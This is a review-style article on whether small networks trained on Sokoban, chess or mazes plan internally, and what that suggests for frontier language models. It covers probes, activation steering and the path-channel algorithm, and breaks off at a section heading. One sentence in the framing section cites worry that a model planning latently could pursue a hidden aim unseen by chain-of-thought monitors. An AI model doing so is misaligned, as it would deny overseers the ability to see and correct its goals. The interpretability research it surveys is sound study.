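# Planning in small networks trained on narrow tasks as evidence about frontier language models

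## What does it mean to say that a neural network plans?

In artificial intelligence, planning means working out a sequence of actions that leads to a goal before carrying it out. Programmers have long written planning into their systems by hand. A conventional chess engine, for example, lists the legal moves, the replies to each and the replies to those, scores the resulting positions and plays the move with the best prospects. Anyone who reads the engine's code can find the lines that do this, but a neural network has no such lines. Its behaviour depends on many numbers adjusted during training. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, people specify how these models learn but not what they learn.

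When a network plays or writes well, it may be planning internally, or it may have learned many rules of thumb that give good results. Researchers have tried to tell the two apart by examining the internals of narrow-task networks, which are trained from scratch on one kind of problem, such as box-pushing puzzles, mazes, finding paths through graphs, or chess. Several of these networks contain something that can reasonably be called a plan. But much of the interest is in frontier language models, the most capable broadly pretrained language models at a given date, and their internals are much harder to interpret.

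### Layers, activations and two kinds of training

A neural network consists of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using a set of weights, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result on. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The numbers the layers compute for a particular input are called activations. Running an input through the layers once is called a forward pass, and it produces one move in a game-playing network or one token (a word or part of a word) in a language model.

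The box-pushing agents play Sokoban, a game in which the player walks around a small grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agents learn by model-free reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a network acts and receives a numerical reward, and the training procedure shifts the weights so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. "Model-free" means that the designers give the agent no explicit world model, which is a component that takes a position and an action and returns the next position. MuZero, a well-known game-playing system, has such a component, and its designers wrote a search procedure that uses it. If a model-free agent plans, it must have learned to do so during training.

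Language models are first trained on a very large body of text to assign probabilities to the next token. To produce text, a model picks a token, appends it and runs again. This training doesn't explicitly require planning and may discourage it, because the model always sees the true preceding text, whatever it would have written itself. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) takes up Bachmann and Nagarajan's suggestion that a model therefore loses little by failing to prepare for a coming word, since the training text supplies the preparation anyway. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that models trained by reinforcement learning on their own outputs face more pressure to plan, because they must continue from their own earlier choices.

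A language model can also plan in writing, by setting out its intermediate steps in a chain of thought before it answers a hard question. Latent planning takes place in the activations and is not written out. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) call these "explicit" and "implicit" planning. The distinction matters partly because people can monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, and Hanna and Ameisen worry that a model with strong latent planning could pursue a hidden aim without alerting such a monitor. Researchers also know much less about what a model can work out within a single forward pass than about what it can do in writing. *The Depth Ceiling*, a 2026 paper, uses planning problems to measure the limit of what a model can work out in a single pass, on the grounds that the experimenter can fix exactly how many steps a problem needs and rule out shortcuts.

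### Why researchers start small

Behaviour alone rarely shows whether a network plans. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a knight fork, an attack by one knight on two pieces at once. A player can find the fork by thinking through what happens next, but a network could simply learn that the pattern tends to be good and play it without looking ahead. Similarly, a Sokoban agent that solves more levels when it gets extra time before its first move appears to be planning, but some other learned trick might produce the same improvement.

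It is easier to look inside a network when the network is small and its task is precisely defined. The main network that Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) analysed in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* has 1.29 million parameters, tiny by the standards of language models. An experimenter can check a supposed plan, square by square, against the moves the agent then makes. People also know how to write a chess engine or a puzzle solver by hand, so they know roughly what sort of computation to look for.

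Small networks also permit a stronger kind of explanation. In a later paper on the same network, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compare their work with Lindsey and colleagues' account of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model. That account consists of many explanations, each valid for the prompt studied. The Sokoban group could read part of the algorithm directly from the network's weights, which are the same on every level the agent plays.

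### Three definitions

Researchers disagree about what a network must do to count as planning. The literature relies mostly on three definitions.

- Taufeeque and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of future actions. A network "causally represents" a plan if a simple model, such as a logistic regression, can extract those actions from the network's current activations, and if modifying the activations alters the actions to match. They define search separately: the network has to come up with several candidate plans, whole or in part, estimate how each would turn out, and pick the one that scores best.
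- Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a closely related Sokoban agent. For them an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence.
- Hanna and Ameisen wrote their definition for language models. The model must have an internal representation of some coming word or concept, and that representation must cause the model to produce the word at least two tokens later (forward planning). It must also cause the model to produce a context into which the word fits (backward planning).

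The second definition differs from the usual one in reinforcement learning, which requires the agent to consult an explicit world model. Bush and colleagues drop that requirement because a model-free agent would fail it by definition. They require only that the agent predict consequences in some way, and they argue that this is close to older definitions of planning. Classical AI treats planning as a search for actions that lead from the current state to a goal state, and neuroscientists have defined it as selecting actions by the desirability of their outcomes.

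In an example from Hanna and Ameisen, a capable language model continues "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant". The choice of "an" over "a" depends on a word that the model has not yet written. If a representation of "accountant" is already active at the word "is", and it raises the probability of "an" now and "accountant" later, then the model meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for latent planning, though it plans only two tokens ahead.

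By contrast, the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" fails the backward condition. The model may well have "Austin" in its activations as soon as it has read "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from saying "Austin" later. But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was called, so the coming word doesn't affect the words that lead to it. The definition of a causally represented plan doesn't include the backward condition. On a natural reading, it would cover both sentences, because in each one a later output can be read in advance and changed.

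The accountant example fits the definition of Bush and colleagues less well. The network represents the coming word, and that representation influences the present word, but there is no evidence that the model evaluated its choice by predicting where it would lead. Search would require the model to represent at least two candidates, say "an accountant" and "a bookkeeper", score them and keep the better one, but the model could get the article right every time while considering only one.

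One might object that even the modest verdict is too generous, because a model could store "an accountant" as a single unit, like a long word, and spell it out without planning. Hanna and Ameisen raise this objection themselves and answer it with a second task. A model reads that there were five dogs and four of them left, and has to continue "Now there" with "is" because the number to come is 1. It is much less plausible that a model stores "is 1 dog" as a single unit. The reply seems fair, though the plan in question is very short.

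Look-ahead is a weaker notion than any of these. It means using information about future moves or states to choose the current move, whether or not the network compares alternatives. Jenner and colleagues claim only look-ahead for their chess network. They tested whether it considers future moves along one line of play, and left open whether it compares several lines, which they would call search.

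Representing a map requires even less than representing a route or searching for one. A network that solves mazes may represent which cells connect to which without representing any route, and it may represent one route without ever having considered another. A good deal of confusion about planning in neural networks arises when writers present evidence that a network has a map and later treat it as evidence that the network searches.

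### Reading activations is not enough

The commonest tool for finding a plan is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from a network's activations. In the Sokoban agent of Bush and colleagues, each layer holds 32 numbers for each square of the board. Call that list *g*. For each possible answer *k* (a box will leave this square upwards, downwards, to the left, to the right, or never) the probe has its own list of 32 weights, *w<sub>k</sub>*, and computes a score

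*l<sub>k</sub>* = *w<sub>k</sub>* · *g*,

and the highest score gives the prediction. The whole probe has 160 parameters. One that small can hardly solve the puzzle on its own, and as a check the authors trained the same kind of probe on the raw picture of the board, where it did far worse. The information must therefore be in the activations.

A probe's ability to recover information from a network does not show that the network uses that information. In his survey *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) records a common assumption that a linear probe reveals features the network relies on, while a more complex one may pick up features that it does not. Even the claim about linear probes is doubtful. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained language-processing models on tasks that either did or did not require a given grammatical property, such as tense.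 Their probes recovered the property about equally well in both cases.

Decoding a model's future outputs from its activations is also not enough to show that it plans, because future outputs are often predictable for other reasons. Hanna and Ameisen describe a hypothetical model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe on its activations could probably predict many numbers ahead, yet the model only needs to add two to the last number and doesn't have to represent the later ones.

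Researchers therefore turn to causal interventions: they change an activation and observe whether the behaviour changes as predicted. They can set the activation to zero (ablation). They can add a chosen direction to it (steering). Or they can run the network on a second input, copy an activation from that run into the first, and see whether the output follows (activation patching). A linear probe lends itself to steering, because the weights that read a concept can also write it. Bush and colleagues replace *g* with

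*g′* = *g* + *w<sub>k</sub>*

at a chosen square, which raises the score for answer *k*, and then watch where the agent goes.

The two kinds of evidence can conflict sharply. Hanna and Ameisen revisited a type of experiment that earlier authors had taken as evidence of planning. They gave language models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. Before a model had written anything, a probe on the last token of the prompt could predict which of four common animals would appear. The probe worked best on Llama-3 8B, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.6 to 0.7. They then replaced the activations at that token, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the probe had found a plan, the other animal should have appeared. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases, and most of the time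 the animal did not change. The generated sentences also showed little sign of preparation. One introduced its fox with the words "small, curious", which would suit almost any animal.

The gap also appears in a network that does have a plan. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe on a Sokoban agent to predict the next box. It reached an F1 of 0.74, but steering with it had the intended effect on the agent's action only about 5% of the time. Their probe for the direction in which boxes will move was more accurate and much better at steering. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) distinguishes these two grades of evidence in language models, using "planning-compatible representation" for cases where a probe can read the coming word unusually well and "causally active planning site" for cases where swapping the activations redirects the output.

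Interventions also have weaknesses. A failed intervention is hard to interpret because the network may keep the same information in several places, and Hanna and Ameisen concede that this could explain part of their result with the animals. A successful one may work partly by damaging the network. Taufeeque and colleagues found that changing the activations too much made their agent act at random. Experimenters guard against this by predicting the specific effect beforehand and comparing it with the effect of a random change of similar size. The interpretation also depends on what the altered activation represents. Overwriting the current 4 with a 10 in the counting model would change every later number, even though the model contains no plan, only a record of its place in the count.

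Some of the narrow-task networks pass these tests convincingly, but their training was unlike a language model's. The Sokoban agent practiced one kind of puzzle millions of times, in a game where failing to look ahead is penalized. A language model is first trained on text of all kinds, and during that training it receives the correct next word even after predicting the wrong one. Jenner and colleagues caution that their chess results allow no immediate conclusions about language models, though the results do prove that planning mechanisms can arise in a network that nobody trained to have them. It remains an open question what, if anything, a planner trained on one task tells us about a broadly trained model.

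## Why does a Sokoban agent do better when it is given time to think?

A trained Sokoban agent solves more levels if it has to wait a few steps before its first move. The most likely reason is that the agent builds its plan gradually and, without the wait, sometimes makes an irreversible push before the plan is complete. It also gains some planning time on its own by walking in circles at the start of a level.

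### The game and the network

In Sokoban, a box in a corner can never come out, and a box at the entrance to a corridor may cut the player off from everything behind it. Joseph Culberson showed in 1997 that the game is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Nobody knows a fast method that works on every level.

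Earlier researchers had built networks whose structure copied a planning algorithm, such as tree search. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind asked whether an ordinary network could learn to plan without that structure. They judged planning by behaviour, without examining the network's internals. They tested whether the agent coped with unfamiliar layouts, learned from little data and did better when given extra time to think.

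Their network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM or DRC, has a memory in the shape of the board. Each layer stores a short list of numbers for every square, and updates it from the numbers on that square and its eight neighbours, using the same weights everywhere (a convolution). The LSTM part, short for "long short-term memory", controls how much of the old memory survives each update and how much new content comes in. Later work mostly uses DRC(3,3), which has three such layers and runs the whole stack three times per move. Each run is called a tick. If *i<sub>t</sub>* is the encoded picture of the board at time *t* and *s* is the content of the memory, one move consists of the updates

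*s<sub>t,n</sub>* = *f*(*i<sub>t</sub>*, *s<sub>t,n−1</sub>*) for *n* = 1, 2, 3,

where *s<sub>t,0</sub>* is the memory left over from the previous move. The network then computes its next action from the final memory. Each move therefore gets nine layers of computation in sequence, and the results carry over to the next move. Information spreads by one square per layer, apart from a shortcut that broadcasts averages and maxima over the whole board, so one would expect a long, winding route to take several moves to work out.

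Each level is a 10×10 board with walls around the edge, four boxes and four targets. After a billion steps of training, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of the ordinary test levels. A large ResNet, a deep convolutional network with no memory between moves, solved 96%, and I2A, an agent with an explicit model of the game, solved 84%. Although the DRC had trained with four boxes, its success rate fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven. On the hardest levels, a larger DRC solved 80% in under 48 minutes, while an explicit tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94% in ten hours.

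Two groups later trained their own DRC(3,3) agents to study their internals. Taufeeque and colleagues trained theirs for two billion steps. Their agent has 1.29 million parameters, fewer than the two million or so in the 2019 paper, but the 2019 team told them that some of the published counts were typographical errors. Bush and colleagues trained theirs for 250 million steps, after which it solved 97.3% of unseen ordinary levels.

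### What extra time changes

During a thinking step, the agent sees the same board again and updates its memory but cannot act. Guez and colleagues made the agent take up to ten of these steps at the start of each level. They tested five DRC networks on the same 5,000 medium-difficulty levels, and the success rate rose by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network, whose memory was a flat list with no board layout, did not improve.

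The more exact figure of 4.7% comes from the replication by Taufeeque and colleagues, which used six thinking steps. Their 2025 paper attributes the same figure to ten steps, but this looks like a mix-up of the two experiments, since the replication's level-by-level count supports six. With six steps, 6.87% of all levels went from failed to solved and 2.23% from solved to failed, a net gain of 4.6 percentage points, from roughly 77% to 81%. The agent solved about three in ten of the levels it had previously failed. It also improved its score on another 19% of levels, usually by finishing faster, and scored worse on 5%. Beyond 16 steps, the success rate dropped slightly.

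These figures depend on the choice of levels. To make the medium set, Guez and colleagues generated new levels and kept those that a smaller DRC failed ten times in a row with its memory wiped before every move. This selects for levels where carrying computation over from one move to the next matters, so thinking time probably helps more there than on ordinary levels. The fully trained agent already solves over 99% of ordinary levels, so it has little room to improve on them.

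In the medium set, levels that need more thinking time tend to have longer shortest solutions. Taufeeque and colleagues also compared when the agent placed each box, and found that on levels it solved only with extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time. In one example, the agent without thinking time moves a box one square to the right and then, while pushing a second box onto its target, blocks the third box's only path. After six thinking steps, it deals with the second box first and solves the level.

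Bush and colleagues designed levels to isolate this kind of mistake. A box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the near box onto its target immediately earns a reward but makes the level unsolvable, because the box then blocks the agent from entering the corridor. They varied the corridor's length and counted how many thinking steps the agent needed to solve at least half the levels. For corridors of length 2, 6, 10 and 14, it needed zero, one, two and three steps, respectively.

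The decoded plans suggest that longer corridors require more thinking steps because they take longer to trace. At first, the agent's planned path leads directly into the near box. During the thinking steps, a second path grows backwards from the far end of the corridor, square by square. When it reaches the entrance, the plan changes and the near box goes to one side. The pattern would be hard to explain if the agent merely recognized a dangerous-looking entrance, because the entrance looks the same in all four cases. Whether this tracing counts as search, and what algorithm the weights carry out, is a separate dispute.

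Taufeeque and colleagues compared eight thinking steps with none and found that most of the benefit appeared within the first 70 million of two billion training steps. The benefit grew a little until about 200 million steps, then held steady on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones. The researchers speculate that the network gets better at taking time to think on medium levels without being forced to, so the forced steps add less.

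Extra time has limits too. Taufeeque and colleagues adapted their agent to boards larger than 10×10 by replacing the part of the network that chooses the action. On most collections of these levels, the agent stopped benefiting after two to four thinking steps, though one large level needed 128. The agent solved another level with up to 16 thinking steps but failed it with 32 or more. It solved zig-zag levels up to 15×15 but failed at 16×16 no matter how long it was given to think. We would not expect this size limit from an algorithm that simply kept extending its plan.

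### Reading the plan as it forms

Bush and colleagues decoded the plans with probes that make a prediction for each square. In addition to the probe for box directions, they trained one to predict the direction from which the agent will next step onto a square. They trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others.

In the middle layer, the box probe reached an F1 between 0.91 and 0.93 for each of the four directions. The comparison probe on the raw picture scored zero for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to the input improved the network probes only slightly, but improved the picture probes much more. The network therefore seems to store its plan for each square at that square.

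The agent's plan resembles a board covered in arrows more than a list of actions such as "left, left, up, right". Bush and colleagues tested for such a list by training probes to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead from an entire layer. These probes had 64 times as many parameters, but did only modestly better than probes that saw just the board. A plan made of arrows leaves some things unspecified, such as the order in which the agent will move the boxes, though the next-box probe of Taufeeque and colleagues recovers part of that order.

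Researchers can use these probes to track the plan during thinking steps. Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps, or 15 ticks, in 1,000 episodes and decoded the plan after each tick. The decoded plan's F1 rose over the 15 ticks in all three layers. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same in their agent. They also found that the chains of arrows leading away from the boxes grew longer.

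The F1 score compares the plan with what the agent later does, so a rising F1 shows that the plan is settling. The agent could still be settling on a bad plan, but it also solves more levels after the same kind of wait, which is evidence that its plans improve.

Bush and colleagues also saved a copy of the agent after every million training steps for the first 50 million. For each copy, they measured how well probes could read the plan and how many more medium levels the agent solved when given five thinking steps. The two quantities rose together. This is weak evidence by itself, because many things improve early in training, but it rules out the possibility that thinking time already helped before the agent had any plan to refine.

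### Changing the plan

To test whether the arrows guide the agent, Bush and colleagues built levels that can be solved in a short way or a long way. Left alone, the agent takes the short way. In one type of level, the agent can walk to the boxes along two different paths. In the other, it can push one particular box to its target along two different routes. They designed 25 levels of each type, then rotated and mirrored them to make 200.

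At every step, the experimenters added the probe's vector for "never" to each square of the short route. They also added the vector for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long route until the agent or the box had passed. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random vectors of similar size.

| Layer changed | Agent takes the long path: probe vectors | Random vectors | Box takes the long route: probe vectors | Random vectors |
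|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors diverted the agent's path surprisingly often, but their success rate varied from one set to the next, with a standard deviation of over 30 points. Presumably some of them happened to make the short path unattractive. The result for boxes in the third layer is the clearest, because random changes almost never worked there.

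Bush and colleagues made another 200 corridor levels. The agent could solve none of them without waiting, but it solved the vast majority after a few thinking steps. Instead of letting it wait, they then wrote in the missing piece of the plan. In one version, this was a single arrow at the corridor entrance, which represented a plan to step there. With that arrow, the agent could solve levels that it otherwise failed, so it was probably using the thinking time to make that piece of the plan.

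All of these levels are handmade and simple. Taufeeque and colleagues ran a tougher test, on hard levels from the standard set. Their box probe reads all three layers and reached an F1 of 0.864. It predicted over 90% of box moves correctly even 50 steps ahead. To change a plan, they made the smallest edit to the activations *h* that raises the probe's score for the new direction to a chosen value *α*:

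*h′* = *h* + (*p* / ‖*p*‖²) · max(0, *α* − *p* · *h*),

where *p* is the probe's list of weights for that direction. They also set the scores of the other directions to zero. Across 24,000 cases, the agent's action changed as intended 49.3% of the time.

Many of the failures occurred when following the new arrow would have pushed a box into an obvious dead end. The experimenters therefore also counted how often at least one of the three alternative directions worked without causing such a dead end, and this happened in 82.5% of cases. This second measure is more generous because it allows three attempts. But the first measure shouldn't be expected to reach 100% either, because the experimenters changed the arrow on only one square and left the rest of the plan pointing the old way, and the network kept revising its plan afterwards. When they stopped intervening, the network usually returned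 to a better plan.

Changing the agent's own planned path succeeded up to 98.8% of the time for Bush and colleagues, but only 7.1% of the time on average, and 20.7% in the best case, for Taufeeque and colleagues. The later work by Taufeeque and colleagues probably explains the difference. It found that the planned path affects the next action only when the agent is not pushing a box. Bush and colleagues tested a stretch on which the agent was just walking, whereas the other test included every kind of move. The plan seems to consist mainly of the arrows for boxes, with the agent's walking fitted around them.

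### Walking in circles

An agent that benefits this much from waiting might learn to wait. The agent studied by Taufeeque and colleagues cannot stand still, because its four actions are all moves, but it sometimes walks in a loop and returns to where it started without touching a box. The researchers call this pacing. Each step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1 points, and the loop leaves the board unchanged, so two billion steps of training should have removed most of the pacing if it were useless.

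They recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium levels. Most begin within the first five steps, when an unfinished plan is most dangerous. They then ran several tests of whether the cycles give the agent time to compute.

The simplest test was to give the agent time to think without walking in a cycle. When it had to take six thinking steps before moving, about 75% of the early cycles disappeared. In a more precise test, the agent was stopped just before it started a cycle and given as many thinking steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the same course as it had after walking the cycle for 30 steps or more, the length of the median solution to an ordinary level. So in most cases, walking the cycle made no difference to what the agent did next.

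The researchers also retrained the network with a fifth action, standing still, and varied its penalty between 0.05 and 0.1 points while keeping the penalty for every move at 0.1. The agents waited more often when the penalty for waiting was smaller, but the total number of steps spent waiting or circling stayed roughly constant, so waiting had replaced circling. The retrained agents solved between 60% and 70% of medium levels, which the researchers regard as similar performance, though the spread is not negligible.

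The probes give more direct evidence about the cycles. On hard levels, the plan had an F1 of 0.51 at the start of a cycle, compared with 0.68 at the same point in episodes where the agent was not circling. During cycles it improved by 0.96 percentage points per step and grew by about 2.0 squares per step, compared with 0.60 points and 1.4 squares outside cycles. These results are consistent with the agent circling when its plan is poor. They are weaker evidence that circling speeds up planning, because a worse plan has more room to improve.

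Some cycles appear to be accidental. A quarter of the early ones remain even when the agent is given six thinking steps. Many cycles bring no more improvement than ordinary steps do, and some persist even when standing still carries a smaller penalty. In one artificial level with two equally good paths, the agent takes three steps to the right, returns, and then goes left, which looks more like indecision than preparation. Agents also circle until time runs out once a level has become unsolvable. Those cases were excluded from the retraining experiment so that they would not distort the count.

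Taufeeque and colleagues describe pacing as "purposeful", a word that should be read narrowly. They trained a probe to detect whether the agent was in a cycle, and it reached an F1 of only 0.31, not far above the 0.13 from always guessing yes. They conclude that the network does not represent that it is circling. The experiments support the view that training kept the habit because the extra time helps the agent more than it hurts, but they don't show that the network stalls deliberately. A network whose preferred move keeps changing while its plan is unfinished could produce the same loops.

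### How much depends on recurrence

Thinking steps can only help a network that carries information from one step to the next. A ResNet computes everything afresh on each move, so it gives the same answer if it is shown the same board again. It might still form a plan, however.

A ResNet trained on Sokoban also seems to plan. Taufeeque and colleagues trained one with 3.07 million parameters, and a box probe on all its layers reached an F1 of 0.845, close to the result for the DRC. The probe predicted moves 50 steps ahead with 80% accuracy. When they probed the layers one at a time, the plan improved through the early and middle layers, reaching an F1 of 0.64. But it did not improve from one move to the next, so the extra time from pacing could not help such a network. The ResNet also solved fewer medium levels, about 60% compared with 77% for the DRC. The detailed results for the ResNet come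 from probes, so the evidence that its plan guides its actions is weaker than for the DRC.

A smaller recurrent network, DRC(1,1), which has one layer and runs it once per move, falls in between. Taufeeque and colleagues could read short-range box moves from it fairly well and long-range ones less well. When it was given thinking steps, its plan improved and over 60% of its early cycles disappeared. But recurrence alone is not enough, since the flat recurrent network in the 2019 experiments gained nothing from extra time to think. A memory laid out like the board also seems to matter.

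Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet and in DRC agents with more or fewer ticks per move. Outside Sokoban, they have preliminary probing results for a DRC agent that plays Mini PacMan. They consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

A study from September 2026 measures the trade-off between memory and depth more systematically. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, trained Sokoban agents built from similar parts to the DRC, but with a single pass through the layers per move. Half of the designs carried their memory forward and half did not. The authors fixed the amount of computation per move at approximately

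*W* ≈ *L* · *E* · *C*(*d*),

where *L* is the number of layers, *E* the number of blocks working side by side in each layer, and *C*(*d*) the cost of one block of width *d*. A network with fewer layers could then afford more or wider blocks in each.

With the smallest budget, the best recurrent agent had four layers and earned a much higher reward than the best non-recurrent agent, which had eight. Across all three budgets, the recurrent agents stopped benefiting from extra layers at two to four. With the largest budget, the non-recurrent agents were still improving at 16 layers but did worse than the recurrent ones. The comparison was repeated with a simpler design to check that recurrence itself was responsible. The only difference between the two versions was one connection that fed the previous step's result back into the first layer. The recurrent version again needed fewer layers.

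They then used probes like those of Bush and colleagues to compare a two-layer recurrent agent with a four-layer one. The four-layer agent had a more complete plan during the first moves of a level, but the two-layer agent caught up within a few moves, and the two performed almost equally well. This suggests that a shallow network can spread its planning over several moves, as long as the early moves are harmless. The forced thinking steps in the earlier experiments guarantee that they are, while pacing does so less reliably.

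Anokhin and colleagues found a similar shift towards fewer layers in small language models trained on about a billion tokens of web text. Their recurrent version feeds the last layer's output back into the first layer at the next token. In an ordinary transformer, the design behind most language models, the last layer's output can reach the first layer only through the token the model writes. Written reasoning is therefore the nearest equivalent of a thinking step, but only a loose one.

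## Does the Sokoban network search, and by what algorithm?

The network plans a route for each box by extending chains of moves from the box and from the targets until they meet. A chain that runs into a wall fades. If there are two routes for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other. Researchers disagree about whether to call this search, mainly because nobody has found a separate calculation of how good each route is.

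Most of the detail comes from a paper on path channels (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of which was titled *Interpreting learned search*. Taufeeque and colleagues had already found pacing in the same DRC(3,3) network, and in this paper they worked out part of its algorithm from the weights.

### Where the network keeps its arrows

Each of the network's three layers holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. A channel is one of those numbers read across the whole board, so the network has 96 channels. The researchers inspected them all by hand. In 20 channels, a strong activation on a square means that the agent will later push a box off that square in a particular direction. One channel might stand for "a box here will go right", for example. Another ten do the same for the agent's own steps, and 29 combine several directions. The researchers call these 59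 the path channels. Of the other 37, eight mainly mark the positions of targets, eight encode the next action, and 21 have no clear meaning.

Two boxes sometimes have to cross the same square in different directions, which a single arrow per square could not represent. The network has short-term channels for roughly the next ten steps and long-term channels for about 10 to 50 steps ahead. If one box will cross a square to the right and another will later cross it downwards, the "down" arrow is at first only in a long-term channel, because the active "right" arrow blocks it from the short-term one. Once the first box has passed, the "right" arrow no longer blocks the "down" arrow, which moves into the short-term channel.

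### One box, two routes

Kernels are the small grids of weights that update each square from its neighbours. Because the network applies the same kernel at every square, a kernel can encode a rule such as "if there is a 'right' arrow here, strengthen 'right' on the next square to the right".

Taufeeque and colleagues illustrate the process with a box that has two equally short, L-shaped routes to its target. In the simplified version of their example below, each route takes six pushes, and the floor around the outside is open so the agent can get behind the box. The arrows show both routes after the network has filled them in.

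| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | box ↓ → | → | → | ↓ |
| 2 | ↓ | wall | wall | ↓ |
| 3 | ↓ | wall | wall | ↓ |
| 4 | → | → | → | target |

The encoder, the part of the network that reads the picture, starts the chains. Its kernels respond to a box or target a few squares away. They might place "right" on a1 and b1, and "down" on a1 and a2, ahead of the box. They also place arrows that lead into the target at the other end, such as "right" on c4 and "down" on d3.

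Other kernels then extend the chains in a straight line. From the box, "right" spreads forwards to c1 and "down" spreads to a3. From the target, "right" spreads backwards to b4 and a4, because a box about to be pushed right from c4 could have been pushed right from b4. Similarly, "down" spreads up column d to d1. Each layer can add a square, so a chain can grow by several squares in one time step.

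Turning kernels join the pieces at the corners. A box pushed right off c1 lands on d1, and a turning kernel converts some of the "right" activation on c1 into "down" activation on d1. Another turning kernel makes the corresponding conversion at a4. These kernels have smaller weights than the straight ones, so chains mostly turn where they can no longer go straight. The chains would also extend past the target and into the walls, but the encoder and the channels that mark targets prevent this by adding negative amounts on those squares.

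Both routes are now complete, and the box's own square, a1, has two arrows. The short-term channels for different directions inhibit one another at the same square, a mechanism known as winner-takes-all. If *d* and *r* are the activations of "down" and "right" on a1, a simplified version of the update is

*d′* = *s<sub>d</sub>* *d* − *c* *r*,  *r′* = *s<sub>r</sub>* *r* − *c* *d*,

where *s<sub>d</sub>* and *s<sub>r</sub>* are the strengths with which each direction reinforces itself and *c* is the strength of the inhibition. In this network, "down" reinforces itself slightly more than "right". With made-up weights of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 and equal starting values, "down" is 1.3 times as strong as "right" after one update and 2.6 times as strong after two. The real network also squashes these values, which pushes the leading arrow towards fully on and the other towards off. In the researchers'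 example, "down" had won by the end of the second time step.

Going down first has no advantage in this level, so a small bias in the weights breaks the tie. To confirm the mechanism, the researchers set the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, and both routes then stayed active.

The network derives the agent's plan from the box's. To push a box down, for example, the agent has to stand on the square above it, so the channels for the agent's steps copy the box's route, shifted by one square. They also extend a path from the agent to the box. Other channels pick out the next step at the agent's square and pass it to the output. After each move, the new picture erases the arrow the agent just followed.

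### Backing out of a dead end

To search, the network must be able to abandon a bad chain of arrows as well as grow one. Taufeeque and colleagues trace a chain on a 20×20 board that grows backwards from the target to a junction, where it can continue straight or turn. It continues straight because the straight kernels are stronger, then turns a corner further on and hits a wall.

The wall square now has a strongly negative activation. The kernels that extend plans also transmit negative values, so the negative activation spreads back along the chain towards the junction. The arrow for going straight weakens there, the arrow for turning becomes the stronger of the two, and the new branch connects with the chain coming from the box. When the researchers forced the activations at the wall to be positive, the network did not backtrack, and its plan went straight through the wall.

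They then searched 512 levels for similar events, in which an arrow lost more than half its strength in one step just after a neighbouring square had gone negative. Making the negative value positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels but only 48.9% in the short-term ones. The researchers attribute the lower figure to short-term arrows also going negative for other reasons, such as losing to a rival direction. This is plausible, but they did not test it by filtering out those cases.

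### How well the evidence supports the account

If the path channels hold the plan, erasing their memory should lower the network's solve rate. At each step, the researchers replaced the contents of chosen channels with what the network would compute from the previous picture alone, starting with an empty memory. This left the channels able to do one step's work but removed anything they had built up earlier. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Part of that gap reflects the larger number of path channels, but doing the same to a random set of 37 path channels still cut the solve rate by 41.3%.

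The researchers also edited channels in 10,000 game positions to make the agent take a different action. Editing the box channels worked 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the best earlier result with probes. Editing the channels for the agent's own path worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% with probes. Editing the channels that carry the next action worked about 99% of the time, which is less surprising because they come just before the output.

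Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, developed the same kinds of path channels and straight-extension kernels, and most also had the winner-takes-all pattern. The algorithm is therefore unlikely to be specific to one training run, although this check compared predictions and weights and did not repeat the interventions. An automatic method labelled the channels and recovered the hand-labelled box and agent channels with an F1 of 73.7%. In the original network, the winner-takes-all pattern appeared after about 19 million training steps, less than 1% of the total.

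The account is incomplete. The averaged kernels look neat, but most of the individual "down" kernels that the researchers plotted do not match the ideal pattern. The researchers cannot explain when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving the agent by a single square sometimes changes the chosen route for no good reason. Some of the unlabelled channels appear to matter on harder levels. The researchers warn that networks with other designs, or trained on other games, may learn quite different algorithms.

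### Why the plan fades on large boards

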